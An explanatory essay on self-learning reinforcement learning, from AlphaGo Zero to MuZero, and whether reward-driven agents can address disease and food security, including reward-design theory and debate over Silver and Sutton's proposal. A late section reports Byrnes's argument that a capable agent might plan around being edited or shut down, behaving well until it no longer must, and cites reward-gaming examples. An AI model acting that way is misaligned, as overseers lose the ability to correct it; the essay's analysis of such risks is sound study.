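# Can AI that learns without human examples tackle open-ended problems such as disease and food security?

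## How systems learn without human examples, and why they need a score

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward that grades what happened, and over time becomes more likely to take the actions that led to higher rewards. Engineers often give such a system a head start by first training it to imitate people. In self-learning, the system skips this step and learns from data it generates by acting, with no human examples to copy. The method is called self-play when a copy of the system acts as its opponent or sets its tasks.

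The best-known case is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that the London company DeepMind announced in October 2017. It was given the rules and began by playing random moves. After three days of practice, it beat the program that had defeated Lee Sedol, a winner of 18 international titles, by 100 games to nil. Its developers at once proposed similar methods for proteins, energy use and new materials. But each step of AlphaGo Zero's training relied on something that a board game provides and that is hard to get elsewhere, including in work on disease and hunger.

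### How AlphaGo Zero learned

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, built AlphaGo Zero around a single neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights. The network takes a board position and returns a list of probabilities, p, and a single number, v. The list has an entry for every possible move and serves as a first guess at what to play. The number v, between −1 and +1, predicts the result for the player whose turn it is. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action, and p is AlphaGo Zero's raw policy.

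Before each move the program improves on the first guess by looking ahead, with a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows a line of moves until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the search averages the resulting v into a running value, Q, for every move along the line. At each fork the search takes the move with the largest value of

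Q + k · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here P is the network's probability for the move, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the number of tries for all the moves in that position, and k is a constant. The second term is large for moves that have a high probability and few tries. It shrinks as n grows, so the choice eventually depends on Q. After 1,600 simulations, which took about 0.4 seconds, the program converts the number of tries for each move into a new list of probabilities, π, which usually favours much stronger moves than p does.

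The program plays both sides in this way until both pass, one resigns or the game reaches 722 moves. Then the rules of Go settle who won. For every position in the game the program stores the search's π together with z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training adjusts the weights, written θ, to make this quantity small:

loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

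The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. The second is smallest when p matches π, so it trains the network to predict immediately what the search needed 1,600 simulations to find. The third term is a small penalty on large weights, which discourages the network from memorising particular games.

In an example with invented figures, only three moves, A, B and C, deserve attention. The network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and predicts v = 0.1, a slight edge. In the search, the positions that follow B have an average value of 0.12, against 0.05 for A and 0.07 for C. The search therefore keeps returning to B and ends with 1,120 visits there, 320 to A and 160 to C. Dividing by the total of 1,600 gives π = 0.2 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.1 for C. The program plays B and wins a hundred moves later, so z = +1 and the first term of the loss is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. The second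 term is −(0.2 × ln 0.5 + 0.7 × ln 0.3 + 0.1 × ln 0.2), or about 1.14. Training then adjusts the weights slightly so that v rises towards 1 and probability moves from A to B. If the program had lost, the first term would have been (−1 − 0.1)² = 1.21, and training would have lowered v.

Only z comes from outside the system. The network learns v by predicting z. The search produces π by averaging many values of v, plus the true score wherever a simulation reaches the end of a game, and p is trained to copy π. In the first games the weights are random and v is meaningless, so the only real information comes at the end, when the rules determine the winner. Without z, the network would learn to imitate a search that averages the network's own noise.

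A win or loss also provides very little feedback. Each game yields only one result, and every position in the game is labelled with it, whether or not the move played there affected the outcome. It takes a great many games to distinguish good moves from lucky ones. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first run, which took about three days. At one bit per game, the results would fit in less than a megabyte.

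After 36 hours, the first run overtook the version that beat Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it beat that version 100–0 under the time limits used in the Seoul match. A second run, with a larger network, lasted 40 days and 29 million games, and produced a player that won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, a program that had started from human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. Satinder Singh, a reinforcement learning researcher who reviewed the work for *Nature*, explained in Nextgov's *DeepMind Has a Bigger Plan for Its Newest Go-Playing AI* that a system that only imitates people can at best become as good as they are.

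### What the game supplied

The phrase "without human knowledge" is a fair description of the program's examples, but the developers did build in other knowledge. They listed it as what somebody would have to replace before the program could learn a different game. Much of that list, along with two features of self-play, can be grouped into four things the program was given.

AlphaGo Zero was given the complete, exact rules of Go. These served as a simulator, a program that predicts the result of an action and so lets a system practise without acting in the world. AlphaGo Zero also needed the simulator during play, to search through possible moves. Elo ratings measure playing strength, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about three games in four. The trained network was rated 3,055 when it played its first guess and 5,185 when it could search.

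Go also has a scoring rule, a procedure fixed in advance that gives any outcome a score. (Statisticians use "proper scoring rule" to mean a way of grading probability forecasts.) Human players stop when both can see who owns what, but the usual ways of counting are not well defined if play ends before the boundaries are settled, as often happens when two beginners play at random. So the developers trained the program under Tromp-Taylor rules, which can score such positions, and held the matches under Chinese rules. The switch did no visible harm. It is a small example of replacing the score that people care about with one that a machine can apply, a step that becomes larger in later cases.

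Third, self-play supplies an opponent of equal strength. A beginner loses every game against a much stronger player, so z is always −1 and the system can't use it to tell better moves from worse ones. Against a copy of itself, the system wins about half the time at every stage, so small improvements show up in the results. Ilya Sutskever, then research director at OpenAI, put it roughly this way in Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018): "Anytime you discover a small thing, your opponent immediately uses it against you." The task gets harder as the system improves, without anyone having to plan the progression.

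Finally, games are easy to repeat. In its first run, the system played about 19 games a second for three days, and losing a game had no consequence beyond the electricity used.

Silver and colleagues described the method as most directly applicable to zero-sum games of perfect information, in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both sides can see the full state of the game.

### AlphaZero and MuZero

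Two successors tested how many of these supplies the method could do without. AlphaZero kept all four but learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues used the same algorithm and network design, and almost the same settings, for all three games, with z = 0 added for a draw. Training took about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, the champion chess program of 2016, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. It won 91.2% of its games against the leading shogi program and 61% against AlphaGo Zero.

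*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the same work, reports that AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess, which comes to about 1,360 finished games a second. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a player could be both general and strong. However, only the training method was general. The team trained a separate AlphaZero from scratch for each game, so no skill carried over from Go to chess.

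MuZero plans without being given the rules. AlphaZero's search used them to determine the position after a move, which moves were legal, and when the game was over. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) replaced all three uses with a model that the system learns from its own play. The model has to predict only what matters for planning, which is the reward, the value of the situation and the best next action, so it need not reproduce the board. With this model, MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it at Go, and set records across 57 Atari video games.

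MuZero did not have to be given the rules, but it still received its reward from outside. In board games the reward was −1, 0 or +1 at the end, and in Atari it was the points on the screen; IEEE Spectrum's *DeepMind's New AI Masters Games Without Even Being Taught the Rules* gives the examples of delivering checkmate and swallowing a yellow dot in Pac-Man. To learn the rules, MuZero also needed an environment that people had already programmed and that it could run as many times as necessary. The version designed to learn from less experience still used 200 million frames per Atari game, or nearly 39 days of continuous play at normal speed.

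The learned model had limits too. In Go, giving MuZero more time to search kept making it stronger, as it would have with a perfect simulator. In Atari, the gains were slight and stopped at around 100 simulations, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suspected that the model was less accurate there. Their model also treated every action as having one definite consequence, and they left chance for later work. Treating a patient or growing a crop would involve a good deal of chance.

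### Problems without a complete score

*The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973), which predates all of these programs, describes the kind of difficulty that disease and hunger pose. In it, Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, set out six marks of a well-structured problem. First, there is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, and a mechanical process for applying it. Second, the solver can represent the starting point, the goal and everything in between. Third, it can represent the moves that lead from one state to another. Fourth, it can fit whatever it learns along the way into the same scheme. Fifth, if the problem involves acting on the world, the solver's picture of what actions do is completely accurate. Sixth, all of this takes a practicable amount of computing. A problem is ill structured to the extent that it lacks these marks.

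Simon's list covers the simulator and the score, and it touches on how easily attempts can be repeated. It omits an opponent, which is a requirement for learning rather than for defining a problem.

Proving a theorem in formal logic meets the first of Simon's conditions, because a proof checker can settle whether a proof is correct. Proof checkers and software tests are both verifiers, which are programs that check answers mechanically. Designing a house does not meet the condition, because no criterion exists at the start. Nobody can list in advance every structure and material an architect might consider, either. An open-ended problem is ill structured in the same way, with no complete scoring rule, no finished list of possible solutions and no agreed point at which it is solved.

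Chess, the design of a drug molecule and the ending of hunger in a region differ on each of the four supplies:

| | Chess | Designing a drug molecule | Ending hunger in a region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rules that serve as a simulator | Complete and short | Useful for parts of the chemistry, poor for what a molecule does in a whole body | Rough models of crops, weather and markets, with little to cover politics or war |
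| A final score | Win, draw or loss | A laboratory can measure binding to a target; benefit to patients shows only in trials | Partial measures such as calories, child growth and food prices, which can move in different directions |
| An opponent of equal strength | A copy of the program | None, unless a program plays the part of an evolving virus | None |
| Cheap repetition | More than a thousand games a second | Days or weeks for a laboratory test, years for a clinical trial | A harvest or two a year, and people go hungry when an attempt fails |

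Learning without human examples partly suits drug design, because a system can measure how tightly a molecule binds to its target and try to maximise that number. But binding is a proxy, a measurable substitute for the real goal, which is a patient who recovers. For hunger, even the choice of proxy is disputed. Cheap grain feeds families in the towns but can ruin the farmers who sell it, and no rule sets how much weight to give each effect.

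Simon thought the boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems was vague, and he considered even chess partly ill structured. Choosing one move is well structured, but playing a whole game is less so, because the player must work from a rough estimate of each position and keep revising it as the opponent replies. AlphaGo Zero has since dealt with much of that difficulty. Its estimate of each position, v, is also rough, but it was corrected using the final results of millions of games. Work on hunger in a region has no comparable supply of final results to learn from.

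He was also optimistic, and saw no reason why artificial intelligence should need a new kind of mechanism for ill-structured problems. His example was an architect designing a house. The client supplies a few wishes and a budget. The architect breaks the house into a floor plan, a structure and a heating system, and recalls further requirements from memory or handbooks as each part comes up, so the task at any given moment is well structured. This is persuasive for architects, but it assumes a large store of requirements that people have already supplied. A system that learns with no human examples has no such store, so it cannot take account of any requirement its designers leave out of the reward.

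### The claim of 2017 and the doubts of 2018

DeepMind's original claim for AlphaGo Zero kept within these limits. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, wrote of applying similar techniques to "other structured problems, such as protein folding, reducing energy consumption" or the search for new materials. They specified structured problems, and their list included neither disease as a whole nor hunger. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, gave the press a wider range of examples. Nextgov quoted him on drug discovery, quantum chemistry and the dream of a room-temperature superconductor. In the same report, Tim Salimans of OpenAI thought the method was not general enough to apply directly to such problems, but was a reasonable first step towards them.

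Later results mostly support the careful version of the claim. According to DeepMind's *AlphaZero and MuZero*, new versions of AlphaZero have found faster algorithms for sorting, hashing and multiplying matrices, and MuZero helps to compress YouTube videos. A computer can grade all of these results. It can check whether a sorting routine works, count its steps and measure the size of a video file. AlphaFold succeeded at protein folding too, but it learned from structures that laboratories had already measured, not from self-play. DeepMind still lists robotics, industrial systems and other "messy real-world environments" among the challenges ahead.

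The best-known doubts date from early 2018, when Quanta Magazine asked outside researchers how far the technique could go. Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington was not sure that the ideas in AlphaZero would generalise readily, and called games "a very, very unusual thing". His concern was the score. In chess the objective is to win, but a self-driving car has to arrive promptly, obey the law and weigh human life in uncertain situations, and somebody has to turn all that into one quantity. He pointed to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 to engage people. By his account, racist insults turned out to be the best way to do that, and Microsoft withdrew Tay within a day. This is called overoptimisation, where a system keeps raising a proxy measure after progress on the real goal has stalled or reversed.

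Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student at Berkeley who worked on robot arms, said that all the celebrated results came from settings a computer can simulate perfectly, whereas a simulated arm misses the details of touch that matter in screwing on a bottle cap. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal added that a true model of the environment is very different from a learned estimate of it, especially when the environment is complex. The article also listed hidden information as an obstacle, but self-taught programs were already making progress on it in poker, where they had begun to beat professionals the year before.

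These objections have not fared equally. MuZero appeared the year after the *Quanta* article and answered part of what Finn and Bengio had said: a learned model could match a perfect one in board games, though it helped less in Atari, which is some way short of a hospital ward. Nothing in MuZero touched Domingos's objection, because its reward came ready-made with every game. For disease and food security that objection is the central one, and researchers who take it seriously have drawn very different conclusions from it. Five views of what should replace the missing score have supporters:

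- The system should act in the world and learn from a grounded reward, one computed from measured consequences and not from someone's opinion of the action beforehand, as David Silver and Richard Sutton have proposed.
- Researchers should carve out the parts of a large problem that do have a checkable score, set the machines to work on those, and leave the remainder to people.
- A learned judge, meaning a model trained or prompted to score answers that no verifier can check, should supply the number, often with the help of a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria.
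- The system should search with no fixed goal and keep whatever is new and interesting, because the steps that lead to a great discovery seldom look like progress towards it at the time.
- The missing score is a symptom, and the main obstacles are slow institutions and disagreement about what would count as success, the feature of social policy that led Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, to call its problems "wicked".

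## The case for learning from measured results in the world

One way to supply the missing score is to take it from measured results in the world, as a grounded reward. The best-known statement of this view is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver, who played a central part in AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. They concede that programs like AlphaZero never moved from closed problems with one exact reward to "open-ended problems with a plurality of seemingly ill-defined rewards".

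The word "seemingly" matters because Silver and Sutton think the world already contains many numbers that could serve as rewards. Their long list of examples includes hunger, yields and health metrics. In their view, earlier systems lacked only a connection to those numbers and a way to choose among them.

### Why opinion sets a ceiling

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn first from human text and then, often, from human opinion. An expert reads the model's advice and marks it good or bad before anyone has followed it. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement and argue that it limits how well a model can perform, because raters can reward only what they already recognise as good.

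Suppose a system proposes an unusual planting date that would raise the harvest. An agronomist who thinks the date is foolish gives it a low mark, training makes the system less likely to propose it again, and nobody finds out what the field would have yielded. A grounded reward avoids this because somebody plants on that date and weighs the crop, and the reward is based on the result.

Silver and Sutton also argue from history that an agent (a system that chooses actions) will keep repeating what its teachers believed if it can't run experiments. An agent trained on the expert answers of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on those of 300 years ago would have reasoned like Newton. People moved beyond each of these views by running experiments.

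People can still supply grounded rewards when they report a consequence they experienced, such as how a cake tasted, rather than judge the recipe on paper. By this test, a patient's own account of pain counts as a measurement, and medicine has few other ways to measure pain.

The argument is sound for a rater who marks down whatever looks unfamiliar. It is weaker where people can recognise a good solution that they could never have found, as readers of a clever proof often do. Silver and Sutton's main evidence also comes from proofs. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program, started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, generated a hundred million more by reinforcement learning, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is impressive support for learning from self-generated data, but AlphaProof could check its attempts with a formal proving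 system, and no comparable check exists for a diet or a farm policy.

### Long streams and learned models

Most exchanges with a language model are short, and little carries over from one to the next. Silver and Sutton want agents that keep learning from experience over months or years. Such an agent could take a step that does no good at first, or even some harm, for a later gain, as a farmer does by leaving a field fallow.

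Waiting years for each result would make learning very slow, so the agent also needs a world model, a learned simulator like MuZero's. In their example, a health assistant is deciding whether to recommend a local gym or a health podcast. It uses its model to predict how each would change the user's heart rate and sleep, recommends the one with the better predicted result, and then corrects the model using the actual outcome.

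Unlike one of MuZero's games, though, a patient's life can't be replayed or sped up. Sutton himself doubts that any model can be complete. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a page for an interview about his new company, Oak Lab, summarises his view that the world is massively more complex than any agent or simulator, so approximations need constant updating. This is a good reason to learn in the field and to distrust a plan that an agent has rehearsed only in its own model.

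Another difficulty is that you can't tell what an action caused just by measuring what happened afterward. If a user's heart rate falls in May, the cause may be the assistant's advice, warmer weather or a new job. AlphaGo Zero overcame this problem by playing millions of games. Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent working on global warming could take its reward from measured levels of carbon dioxide. That reward is grounded, but the effect of any one experiment would be too small to distinguish from everything else that changes those levels.

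### A reward that the user can correct

A fixed reward would not suit a general assistant because users have different goals, such as getting fit or learning Spanish. Silver and Sutton therefore propose a two-level scheme with an adjustable reward. A neural network takes in the agent's exchanges with the user and measurements from the environment, and returns a single number. At the lower level, the agent learns by trial and error to raise that number. At the upper level, users report how satisfied they are, and training adjusts the network so that it selects and weights the measurements better. Because measurements are plentiful but user feedback is scarce, they hope a little human data can guide a lot of learning. They present the scheme as a sketch and report no experiment with it.

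One of their examples is a user who asks the assistant to "improve my fitness", for whom the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The simplest network would be a weighted sum:

R = a · (fall in resting heart rate, in beats a minute) + b · (change in nightly sleep, in hours) + c · (change in daily steps, in thousands)

The figures below are invented. All three weights start at 1, and the assistant can choose between two plans, a walk at dawn and a walk at lunchtime. The running club opens later.

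| Plan | Fall in heart rate | Change in sleep | Change in steps | R with all weights 1 | R with sleep weight 4 | R with step weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk at dawn | 1 | −1.5 | +6 | 5.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Walk at lunchtime | 2 | +0.5 | +2 | 4.5 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Evening running club | 2 | −0.5 | +5 | 6.5 | 5 | 4 |

With equal weights, an hour of sleep counts for only as much as a thousand steps, or about ten minutes of walking, so the assistant recommends the dawn walk, by 5.5 to 4.5. After a month the user is exhausted and gives the plan 3 out of 10. The assistant then tries the lunchtime walk, and the user gives it 8. The ratings now contradict the rewards, so training corrects the weights, though only after the user has had a tired month. Any sleep weight above 1.5 is enough to put the lunchtime walk ahead, and at 4 it wins by 6 to 1.

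However, training could also have fixed the order by cutting the weight on steps to anything below 0.75. Both corrections fit everything the user has said so far. But when the running club opens, the assistant keeps recommending the lunchtime walk if the sleep weight was raised, and switches to the club if the step weight was cut. Further feedback would show which correction is right, but each answer takes a month, and in farming it might take a season.

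No choice of weights can account for something the sensors miss. If the lunchtime route is damaging the user's knee, the weighted sum gives it the same reward as a flat route with the same heart rate, sleep and steps. Silver and Sutton partly address this, because their network also takes in what the user tells the assistant. A complaint about the knee could change the reward, but only if the user notices the damage and connects it with the walk.

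### Can one number express a goal?

The scheme ends in a single number, and researchers have developed theories about whether that is enough. In "Reward is Enough" (2021), Silver, Sutton and two colleagues proposed that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". They reasoned that even a simple goal requires many skills in a complicated environment. For example, an animal that only has to survive the winter must find food, remember where it hid the food and avoid predators.

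If that is right, a reward can produce a capable agent. The claim that some reward describes the goal of ending hunger needs a separate assumption, Sutton's older reward hypothesis, that anything we mean by a goal amounts to maximising the expected total of one number received over time.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when this holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences among possible histories, and among gambles over histories. A reward that depends only on the latest experience can reproduce those preferences if, and only if, they meet five conditions:

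- For any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
- If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- If A is at least as good as B, then a coin toss between A and C is at least as good as the same toss between B and C.
- If B lies between A and C in value, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- An event that comes first may shrink the difference in value between two possible futures, or leave it alone, but it can't reverse their order.

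The first four come from the standard theory of rational choice under risk. The fifth lets the value u of a history build up step by step. If event t comes first and the history h follows, then

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for the event and γ(t), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the rest still counts.

These conditions are more restrictive than they look. The first rules out goals that contain outcomes nobody can compare, as *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also stresses. A health ministry that can't say how many hip operations equal one child's life lacks the complete set of preferences that a reward would have to express. The ministry will still have to set a budget, and one could infer a preference from it, but that would assign a fixed weight to a question the ministry hasn't resolved.

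Bowling and colleagues show with an abstract example that the coin-toss condition fails for goals with a firm limit. In a farming version, a ministry wants the largest harvest, provided that groundwater does not fall on average. Plan A yields 5 tonnes a hectare and leaves the water table where it is. Plan B yields 10 tonnes but lowers it by a metre, so the ministry prefers A. Now suppose that a coin toss decides each year whether farmers follow the chosen plan or plan C, which yields 2 tonnes and raises the water table by a metre. A with C averages 3.5 tonnes and raises the water table by half a metre. B with C averages 6 tonnes and leaves the water table unchanged on average, so the ministry now prefers B, a reversal that no single reward can match.

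A designer could try a reward of one point per tonne, plus six points for each metre of water gained and minus six for each metre lost. Plan A then beats plan B by 5 to 4, as it should. But A with C also beats B with C, by 6.5 to 6, so the farmers give up 2.5 tonnes for no reason the ministry would recognise. The result means that making the limit part of the reward changes the goal, though a designer can still give an agent a reward and a limit as separate instructions.

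The last of the five conditions fails when the right action depends on what the agent does elsewhere. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied Markov reward, the usual kind, which depends only on the current situation and action. They considered three ways to specify a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of events. For each, they proved that some tasks have no Markov reward that expresses them.

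The simplest case has two situations and two actions, and the agent may do either thing first so long as it does the other thing next. Crop rotation is like this. A farm plants maize or beans in spring and again in autumn, and the farmer accepts either order but never the same crop twice. If the reward depends only on the season and the crop, then

(spring maize + autumn beans) + (spring beans + autumn maize) = (spring maize + autumn maize) + (spring beans + autumn beans)

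because both sides add up the same four rewards. The two rotations therefore can't both score higher than the two repeats.

The designer can easily fix this by including the last crop in the agent's description of the situation and rewarding a change. So the theorem still allows a single reward, provided somebody has decided which parts of the past matter. Rewarding whole histories would avoid that decision, but the number of possible histories grows so fast with their length that Abel and colleagues doubt such rewards are reasonable to learn from. They also provide efficient algorithms that find a Markov reward for a given task and environment or establish that none exists, but somebody must specify the task first.

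In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022), Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh observe that if the goal is one particular policy, a suitable reward always exists: +1 for the action the policy prescribes and −1 for any other. But to write that reward for hunger, someone would already have to know what to do about it.

*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a reply to "Reward is Enough" by Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, is the most direct attack on using a single number as the reward. Vamplew and colleagues want agents to receive a separate reward for each objective. Their best-known point is that a weighted sum of objectives can rule out a compromise, whatever the weights. For example, three food programmes might be scored out of 10 for calories and for farm income. One scores 10 and 0, another 0 and 10, and a compromise scores 4 and 4. With a weight w on calories and 1 − w on income,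 the totals are 10w, 10 − 10w and 4. One of the first two always gets at least 5, so no weights will select the compromise, though many governments would choose it.

This is less of a problem for the scheme in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* than it might be, because a neural network doesn't have to add the scores. It could return the lower of the two, in which case the compromise wins by 4 to 0. Strict priorities are harder to handle. If even the slightest reduction in hunger must outweigh any gain in income, and both vary continuously, no single number can represent the goal.

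Vamplew and colleagues make a practical point too, and I think it is the more damaging one for Silver and Sutton.

An agent that sees only the combined number learns nothing about its parts, so it has to relearn whenever the weights change, while one that tracks each objective separately can adjust almost at once. The two-level scheme is meant to change the weights every time a user complains. Silver and Sutton could have the agent track each objective separately and keep the rest of their proposal, because the network already receives the measurements separately.

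### Who chooses, and who can correct

None of these theorems shows that measured rewards can't work, but the difficulty now lies in choosing the signals and their weights. The network can select only among the measurements it receives, and a company or a ministry decides which sensors to install and whose answers to collect. In intensive care for sepsis, for instance, a designer must choose between survival, which is known only later, and blood pressure, which a monitor reads continuously. When signals conflict, Silver and Sutton let the user's goal decide. That is reasonable for one person's fitness, but a region has millions of users who want different things, and the people who give feedback may not be the ones going hungry.

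In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Steven Byrnes argues that the scheme fails even for one user. Byrnes works full time on how to make reinforcement learning agents pursue what their makers intend. He agrees that agents could become superhuman by learning from experience, and his worry starts from that possibility.

Byrnes pictures the upper level as two buttons, "good" and "bad", that adjust the weights on perhaps a hundred measurements. He thinks every possible setting of those weights is dangerous once a sufficiently capable agent maximises it. For example, an agent that maximises fitness readings might force its user to exercise for ever. This problem is called overoptimisation, and choosing better among the settings doesn't help if all of them are bad.

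With today's systems, feedback often catches the problem in time. Byrnes mentions an agent in a boat-racing game that scored points by spinning in circles, a fault that programmers can fix by changing the reward. But an agent that plans well enough will foresee that people may edit it or switch it off, and will plan around that like any other obstacle, perhaps by behaving well until it no longer has to. He expects the cycle of finding and fixing faults to work and be profitable up to some level of ability, then fail abruptly.

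He also considers the lack of human examples a danger in itself. A language model picks up some ordinary decency from the human text it imitates, but an agent that learns almost everything from rewards does not. In terms of Simon's example, the agent would lack even the requirement not to harm the client.

Near the end of their paper, Silver and Sutton acknowledge two safety risks. Agents acting on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and moving away from human ways of thinking may make systems harder to interpret. They also argue that learning from experience has three safety advantages. First, an agent that keeps learning can adapt when hardware breaks or a pandemic changes society, and it can notice that it is causing distress and change its behaviour. Second, people can correct a bad reward bit by bit. If a machine were told to make paperclips, signs of human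 concern would alter its reward long before it used up the Earth. Silver and Sutton compare this with the way people revise the goals they set for one another, and admit that it offers "no guarantee of perfect alignment". Third, experience in the physical world takes time, which may slow AI's self-improvement.

Incremental correction is a good answer when harm shows early, people can undo it, and the agent doesn't interfere with the means of correction. A fitness assistant will usually meet those conditions. Byrnes objects that a very capable agent would interfere, and the paper gives no reason to think it wouldn't. In a podcast passage that Byrnes quotes, Silver said of such a system, "We're not there yet", and called for an enormous amount of research. Byrnes argues from how the algorithms work and has no experiment showing that every weighting is dangerous. He thinks a safe reward function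 probably exists but says nobody knows how to write it.

Correcting an agent after it makes a mistake is a weaker safeguard in medicine and farming, even if the agent never resists correction, because some harm can't be undone. A drained aquifer may not refill in a farmer's lifetime, and correcting the agent's weights can't help a patient who has already died from a bad treatment. Silver and Sutton find it reassuring that real-world testing limits how fast AI can improve, but that limit also slows useful work. Their own example is a new drug, which still needs trials that can't be completed overnight.

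### Silver's company

Silver has since left DeepMind to pursue the programme at Ineffable Intelligence, a company in London. Its stated aim, quoted in The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*, is an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". According to a Dutch news report, Welingelichte Kringen's *AI slaat verkeerde weg in, zegt toponderzoeker*, Silver has compared success with Darwin's, since it would produce a law that explains all intelligence as Darwin's explained all life. In Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver*, which draws on his *WIRED* interview, he compares human data to a fossil fuel that provided a shortcut, and self-learning to a renewable source. He also expects a superintelligence to discover new forms of science, technology, government and economics on its own, where many of the problems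 have no score to measure success.

Investors have taken the idea seriously. Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first round of venture funding ever in Europe, Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. Its backers included Nvidia, Google and a British state fund for AI, according to Welingelichte Kringen. In June the company chose Google Cloud to supply Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. It plans to use them to build reinforcement learning "superlearners", as Adshead (2026) calls them in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*.

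Money and chips show confidence in Silver, much of it justified by his record, but they are not evidence that learning from measured rewards can work on an open-ended problem. Three of the six senior hires Kahn reported in September worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, and another helped build Google's MetNet weather prediction models. Ineffable confirmed the appointments and declined to comment further.

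## The case for turning real problems into problems with a checkable score

Silver and Sutton look for a reward among the world's measurements, whatever the goal. Other researchers would leave a goal like curing malaria to people and look for smaller problems within it that a computer can score. Curing malaria has no complete scoring rule, but predicting the shape of one of the parasite's proteins does, because a laboratory can measure the shape and a program can compare the prediction with it. This approach has produced the most results, including AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, and hundreds of proofs in research mathematics in 2026.

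### What makes a problem suitable

Demis Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (Hassabis, 2024), he listed three things that make a problem suitable for AI: a massive space of possible solutions, a clear objective to optimise, and either a lot of data or an accurate and efficient simulator. The system learns a model from the data or the simulator, then uses it to guide a search towards solutions that score well. His examples included finding the best move in Go and the best drug molecule.

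A vast search space counts in a problem's favour because people can't search it by hand. The criteria are also less strict than the conditions AlphaGo Zero learned under. A problem doesn't need an opponent, and it can have data instead of a simulator, even if people had to collect all the data. A problem can therefore meet the criteria without suiting a system that learns with no human examples.

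In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei points out that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve, but checking a finished one is trivial. Engineers need years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether the site works. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He also predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify.

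Wei names five properties that make a task verifiable. The table applies them to two of his examples, a packing puzzle and a new diet, and to protein shapes.

| Property | Fitting 11 equal hexagons into the smallest possible hexagon | Predicting a protein's shape | Finding a diet that benefits the general population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes, smaller is better | Yes, closer to the measured shape is better | Only partly, since long life, low cost and enjoyment can conflict |
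| A check takes seconds | Yes | Yes, once a laboratory has measured the shape | No, it takes years |
| Many checks can run at once | Yes | Yes, for proteins already measured | Only with a great many volunteers |
| The score closely tracks quality | Exactly | Closely | Loosely, because people differ and stray from diets |
| Solutions can be ranked | By size | By average error | Roughly |

Wei's explanation is that a neural network learns most when it can make many attempts and get a clear signal from each. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, likewise says verifiability is the feature of a task that best predicts whether AI can learn it. He focuses on how far an AI can "practice" the task. In the passage Willison (2025) quotes, this means being able to start a new attempt, make many of them and receive a reward.

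It is hard to dispute that easy checking helps, but Wei's evidence for a law is weaker. He points out that AI has solved most of the benchmarks (standard tests) that researchers have proposed, and that most of these are easy to verify. He also says that a benchmark lacking the first four properties would struggle to become popular. The record therefore contains few tasks that are hard to verify, so we can't use it to judge how much worse AI does on them.

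People can also make a task easier to verify by doing some of the work in advance. Wei gives the examples of writing an answer key for a mathematics competition and a thorough set of tests for a piece of software. Building the equivalent answer key for proteins took decades.

### AlphaFold and its answer key

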